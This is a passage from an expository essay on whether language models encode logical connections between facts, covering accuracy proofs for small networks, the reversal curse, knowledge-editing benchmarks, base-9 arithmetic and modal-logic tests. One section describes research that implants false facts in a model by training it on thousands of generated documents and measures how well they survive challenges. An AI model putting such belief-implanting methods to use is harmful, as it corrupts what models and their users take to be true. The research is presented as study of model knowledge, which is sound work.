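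Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found a trade-off throughout between how much computation a proof needs and how much accuracy it can guarantee. The networks were right on more than 99% of inputs. A proof whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values could guarantee accuracy well over 90%, but the proofs that needed the least computation guaranteed less than half. Strategies that used a more accurate explanation of the network gave better guarantees for the same amount of computation. Even a guarantee of 95% allows nearly 840,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, so it is much weaker than a claim that the network must be right.

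A proof of this kind is mainly evidence of reliability. A look-up table with all 16.8 million answers would be perfectly reliable too, and a computer could prove it by checking each entry, but that proof could not be much shorter than the table. If a short proof gives a good guarantee, a few facts about the weights must determine the answers to a great many inputs, so the network contains something closer to a general rule, which can be read from the proof.

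Researchers have since extended the method, but only to other very small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a type of layer that most language models have but the first networks lacked. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs. The proof ran about three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable proof for a working language model. The disturbances in one layer feed into the next, and the worst-case estimate soon becomes too pessimistic to be useful.

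Language adds a difficulty that faster computers would not remove, because a proof needs an exact statement of the right answer for every input. "The largest of four numbers" is exact, but no one has a formula that identifies every text implying that Tom is a bachelor. A writer can imply it indirectly, such as by joking about his flat or mentioning that his third engagement has also been broken off.

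## Changing a fact or a rule and checking what follows

A researcher can change one fact in a language model and check which of its other answers change. This avoids having to list every text that implies, for example, that Tom is a bachelor, which nobody can do. If the model encodes a necessary relation between facts A and B, changing A should also change B, while facts merely associated with A should stay the same.

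Take the Atomium, a monument of nine steel spheres in Brussels, and suppose a researcher changes a model so that it places the Atomium in Lisbon:

| Claim | After the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Atomium is in Brussels | Becomes false | A building can't stand in two cities at once |
| Lisbon has the Atomium | Becomes true | This is the same fact in the other direction |
| The Atomium is in Portugal | Becomes true | Lisbon is in Portugal |
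| The Atomium has nine spheres | Stays true | A building keeps its shape wherever it stands |
| The Grand-Place is in Brussels | Stays true | Nobody moved the square |
| Engineers built the Atomium for a fair in Brussels | Unclear | Someone may have moved it later, or the fair may have been in Lisbon |

It is a contingent fact that Lisbon is in Portugal, but the step from Lisbon to Portugal relies on a conceptual necessity about location:

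$$\text{In}(x, y) \wedge \text{In}(y, z) \rightarrow \text{In}(x, z)$$

A model could also get the claim about Portugal right by association, since "Lisbon" and "Portugal" often occur together. So the researcher should ask about things that are associated with Lisbon but don't follow from being there. For example, many buildings in Lisbon have painted tiles on their fronts. If the edited model describes the Atomium as tiled, the change has probably spread by association.

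Researchers have given models a changed fact or rule either by altering the weights or by stating it in the prompt. Altering the weights has a more lasting effect than steering, which affects only a single run.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on a fact in one direction often can't give it in the other, even though the reverse is the least that should follow from it. They trained GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, with 30 paraphrases of each. GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, which was the order used in training, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. For other facts, where the name came first in training, GPT-3 was no more likely to produce the correct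 name from the description than a random one. Adding different facts to the training data in both orders didn't help.

Identity is symmetric, so "A is B" entails "B is A". A model such as GPT-4 could answer in either direction when the fact was in the prompt, so the failure doesn't show that the models couldn't make this inference. The problem was with what training had stored in the weights.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is more tentative, since GPT-4 may have learned to avoid giving information about private people. The model is also too old to show how often current models fail.

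Later work attributes the reversal curse partly to training language models from left to right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" in this order reinforces predicting B after A but never directly reinforces predicting A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on the forward facts leaves the weights that would store the reverse facts at zero, so the right answer scores the same as the wrong ones. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored 0%.

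Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, show that reading order can't be the whole explanation. They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on facts in which each person and relation had a single vector instead of a name made of tokens. The training data gave many facts in both directions and others in only one. On the directions left out of training, the networks scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

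With ordinary names, Wang and Sun suggest, two things go wrong. A network may represent a person differently when reading the name than when predicting it, so what it learns about one doesn't reach the other. Names also overlap. Let **a** and **b** be a network's vectors for two people, and let α and β be the patterns of activity that their names produce one step earlier. In a simplified layer, one training step on both changes **a** by

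$$\Delta \mathbf{a} = -\eta \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{a}} - \eta\, (\alpha \cdot \beta)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{b}}$$

where L is the penalty and η sets the size of the step. The first term is the change that improves predictions about the first person. The second is interference from the other person, and it grows with the overlap between the names. In a network that Wang and Sun designed to avoid the curse, performance fell as more people shared a first or last name.

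A simpler remedy is to train a model on each text both forwards and with its words in reverse order, keeping names intact. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, and performance on reversed questions improved greatly. But a model that answers in both directions may just have stored the two directions as separate facts.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for evidence of this by comparing two kinds of training that hide words and make the model restore them. On facts about invented celebrities, BERT-Large answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly after one kind, and Gemma-3 4B answered 45.0% after the other. Both scores fell to 0% if training never required the model to predict the name that the reversed question asked for. The models' hidden state for a fact was far from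 their hidden state for its reverse. In Gemma, a linear probe could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact.

Two separate entries explain these results better than a single fact that the model can read in either direction, though Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe would miss a more complicated link. A more direct test would be to edit one direction and ask about the other. If a model had learned both "the Atomium is in Brussels" and "Brussels has the Atomium", and editing the first left the second unchanged, its two correct answers would not have depended on each other.

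### Ripple effects of an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences with a benchmark called RippleEdits. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of its six criteria concern answers that should change:

- Logical generalisation: Carminowe must now have Prince as a brother.
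- Composition through the new fact: the professions of Prince's siblings must include Carminowe's.
- Composition through another subject: the founder of Paisley Park Records is Prince, so the founder's siblings must include Carminowe.
- Other names: the edit must also apply to "Prince Roger Nelson".

The other two concern answers that should stay the same. Prince must keep his existing sister, and his mother must not change.

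Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. They tested three methods that change a model's weights, on models with up to 20 billion weights, and average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same person, but other consequences were less reliable. ROME, a method that makes a small change to one part of the network, scored 53.8% on logical generalisation in GPT-J for edits about randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for edits about popular subjects, which have more facts that depend on them.

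The edits also changed answers that should have stayed the same. In GPT-2, only 34% to 39% of answers about unaffected relations stayed the same, depending on the method, while answers about logical consequences were right 27% to 39% of the time. So the edits didn't separate what had to change from what didn't. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers after ROME edits in each of three models, the model had given the old answer in only 20% to 27% of cases. In the rest, it gave no answer or a new wrong one.

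Writing "Imagine that ..." and the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the model's weights. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, this method scored 29 points higher than ROME, which edits the weights. GPT-3 averaged 78% to 90% with the prompt method. LLaMA evidently could draw many of the inferences that it failed to draw after an edit to its weights.

Later papers still report difficulties. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance falls as a question needs more intermediate steps, and *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest kind of ripple effect. Two other papers link the spread of an edit to similarity inside the model. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that an edit carries over to a related fact more successfully when similar weight changes would make the two facts more probable. *Efficiently Quantifying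 and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal space. If that is right, an edit spreads to facts the model stores in a similar way, whether or not they follow from the edit.

### Edits with no correct result

Tests like RippleEdits need an answer key, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often there can't be one. Suppose we tell a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the new fact doesn't settle which. If we tell it that the moon is made of cheese, one possible consequence is that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told everyone it was rock. Edits also usually come without a source or evidence, so it is unclear how much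 else the model should revise to accept them.

The objection applies to the fair in Brussels but not to the claim that Lisbon now has the Atomium. A conceptual consequence must hold in every version of events that fits the edit, so it is a better test item than a merely likely one, provided the edit doesn't change what the words mean.

To get a definite answer for likely consequences, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate one. They trained a small transformer on 204 million tokens of generated sentences about people and places. In this world, where a person studied affects how likely each occupation is. When an edit gave a woman called Grace Stone Coates a new university, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The calculation is

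$$P(\text{politician}) = \sum_u P(\text{politician} \mid u)\, P(u \mid \text{Coates})$$

where u ranges over universities. With invented numbers, if 60% of the new university's graduates are politicians, 2% of everyone else's are, and the edit makes it 95% certain that she studied there, the result is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.57.

After the edits, the transformer gave the new university every time, but when the occupation should also have changed, it gave the right one only 1% of the time. The probability it assigned to the edited sentence followed by "is true" also didn't rise to match the probability of the sentence itself, though the two had already disagreed badly before the edits. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better.

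The link between university and occupation was a correlation, and the edit didn't spread along it. An edit's failure to spread therefore doesn't show that the model had learned only a correlation. The transformer had probably memorised each person's occupation separately, so the stored occupation didn't depend on the university. The calculated answer is also debatable outside this artificial world. Someone who had often read that Coates produced films, and then learned that she had gone to a different university, would probably still think she produced films.

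### Facts implanted through documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) changed models by training them on documents instead of a single sentence. For each of 24 false facts, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Another model turned each description into 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbook passages, and they trained Llama 3.3 70B on these together with ordinary web text.

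They measured how deeply the model believed a fact, meaning how far the fact behaved like one it had learned in ordinary training. One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The tests were of three kinds:

- **Generality.** The model had to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these mentions the false temperature, but all depend on it.
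- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that someone had trained it on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They trained probes on the hidden states of ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted fact. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they searched for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements implanted in the same way.

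Training on documents did well on most of these tests. A persuasive prompt also made the model use the false fact in its work, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. AlphaEdit, a recent method for editing weights directly, did poorly throughout. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), training models to accept whatever facts the prompt supplied worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned those facts when challenged repeatedly.

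The results for documents depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Did it survive challenges? | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In two of five cases |
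| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, an inconsistency that a single score for belief would hide.

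The probe may have detected something about the style of the generated documents instead of disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that the direction separating implanted falsehoods from true statements partly tracked whether a text was hypothetical and whether it was normal. Their generated documents also used more words for surprise than ordinary web text does.

### Entrenchment or volume of text

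Implausible facts were harder to implant. This looks like entrenchment in Quine's sense, where a belief resists change because many other beliefs would have to change with it. But it could also be because more text contradicts the implausible facts. Physics books often state the inverse square law, whereas few pages discuss what Dustin Johnson turned down.

Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the untrained model gave to the false answer predicted success fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. This doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since the model may give a falsehood a low probability either because it conflicts with many other facts or because many pages contradict it.

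Most implanted facts took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious ones benefited from more. Repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same amount of training, cut success for one egregious fact from 80% to 50%. When the number of documents was fixed, writing them from more varied instructions made little difference to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. So how far a new fact spreads depends on the variety of the supporting text as well as its volume. This is roughly what we would expect from Quine's picture, because varied documents change many of the surrounding beliefs at once.

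A better experiment would choose claims for which volume and entrenchment differ. A company's slogan may appear on millions of pages, although almost nothing else depends on it. Hardly anyone writes that people can't walk through closed doors, but a great deal depends on that. A researcher could train a model on equal numbers of documents contradicting each claim. If the slogan were harder to override, explicit repetition would be the better explanation.

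Even this comparison might not separate them completely, because every story in which someone opens a door is indirect evidence that people can't walk through closed ones. In a system that learns only from text, a belief may become entrenched because so much text depends on it. Neither measure would then identify conceptual necessities, since much text also depends on gravity, which isn't a conceptual necessity.

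### Arithmetic in base 9

Putting the change in the prompt avoids the problems of editing weights and lets a researcher change a rule as easily as a fact. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) did this with two-digit addition in several bases, including base 9. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" stands for nine. So 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over. A model that adds in base 10 as usual will answer 62.

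A wrong answer might only mean that the model didn't understand the instruction. To check this, the researchers also asked it which number comes after a given one (in base 9, 20 comes after 18).

*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the results of GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on eleven such tasks with altered rules. The models had some general ability to solve the tasks, but they often relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer well to the new rules. These models are now several generations old.

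Writing the sum in base 9 changes only the notation. Twenty-five plus thirty-two is still necessarily fifty-seven. A model that answers 62 has tied its procedure for adding to base 10. This doesn't show that it treats addition as a contingent fact, but it does show that a perfect score on ordinary sums is weak evidence that a model has learned anything more general than the usual procedure.

### Modal formulas with opposite answers

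*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) changes the rules for the word "necessarily". In modal logic, a statement is necessary at a world if it is true at every world accessible from there, and possible if it is true at at least one. Different rules about which worlds are accessible make different inferences valid. Andrieu and Sileo gave models the same premise and conclusion under two sets of rules that lead to opposite answers, and checked the answers with automated theorem provers.

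In one pair, the premise is that a signal is active and an alarm is sounding at the current world. The conclusion is that from every accessible world, one can reach a world where both are true. If accessibility is symmetric, the conclusion follows, because the current world is accessible from each of those worlds. If accessibility is only reflexive and transitive, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose there are two worlds, each accessible from itself, and world 2 is accessible from world 1 but not the other way round. If the alarm sounds only at world 1, it doesn't sound at any world accessible from world 2.

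Other pairs changed the rules about objects, such as whether an object can disappear between one world and the next. A model got credit for a pair only if both answers were right. One that ignored the rules would give the same answer twice and score 0%, and random answers would score 25% on average. Andrieu and Sileo also balanced 160 pairs so that a model that matched each rule to a fixed answer, without reading the formulas, would score 50%. On these pairs, the results were:

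| Model | Both answers right |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning switched on | 88.1% |

Four of the five models did worse than the 50% baseline when they had to answer directly. Claude Sonnet 5 lost points because it didn't always answer in the required form. Among the pairs where both its answers were readable, it got 89.7% right.

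With the same prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 7 pairs correct when it answered directly and 141 when it could reason before answering. It could therefore do far more than its direct answers showed. Reasoning did not remove every error, and Andrieu and Sileo warn that a plausible derivation can still rely on a property that doesn't follow from the rules.

When the researchers left the accessibility rules out of a larger set of problems, the models' answers fitted familiar systems of modal logic fairly consistently. Andrieu and Sileo therefore distinguish knowledge of modal logic from semantic control, their term for letting the stated rules determine the answer. The wording of the rules also affected accuracy. On 50 pairs from the larger set, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38% when the prompt named the conditions, 6% when it defined them in English, and 44% when it used formal notation.

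These problems test whether a model can reason with a stipulated meaning of "necessarily". A model could solve all of them without encoding which relations are necessary, because modal logic alone doesn't imply that bachelors must be unmarried but need not own phones.

### What a failed update shows

When an update doesn't spread, the model may lack a connection between the two facts, the edit may have bypassed or damaged the connection, or the model may not have used it when answering. Hase and colleagues add the possibility that a model is imitating many different writers, so that an edit changes its answers in the voice of one writer but not another. A researcher can narrow this down by asking the same question in three ways:

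| New fact in the weights, direct answer | New fact in the prompt, direct answer | New fact in the prompt, with reasoning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The edit was faulty or the weights stored the fact in one direction only |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model has the connection but needs reasoning to use it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The connection may be missing |

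The reversal curse and many of the failures on RippleEdits probably come from faults in how facts are edited or stored, since the same or similar models did much better when the fact was in the prompt. The results on modal formulas suggest a connection that a model uses only when it reasons.

But a model can also answer correctly by copying words from the prompt. If the prompt contains "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", a model asked to describe Hawthorne can copy the words before "is" without using the symmetry of identity. A good control would replace "is" with "admires". If the model still describes Hawthorne as the composer, it has copied the words, and its correct answer to the original question is no evidence that it used that symmetry.

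To test for conceptual necessity, a researcher could train a model on documents about an invented married man, Edwin Marl, who owns a phone, and then on documents that mention in passing that he is a bachelor again. When asked directly, the model should no longer say that he has a wife, but it should still say that he has a phone. If it still says he has a wife, the researcher can put both sets of documents in the prompt and let the model reason. The failure begins to count against a connection between "bachelor" and "unmarried" only if the model gives the same answer after that.
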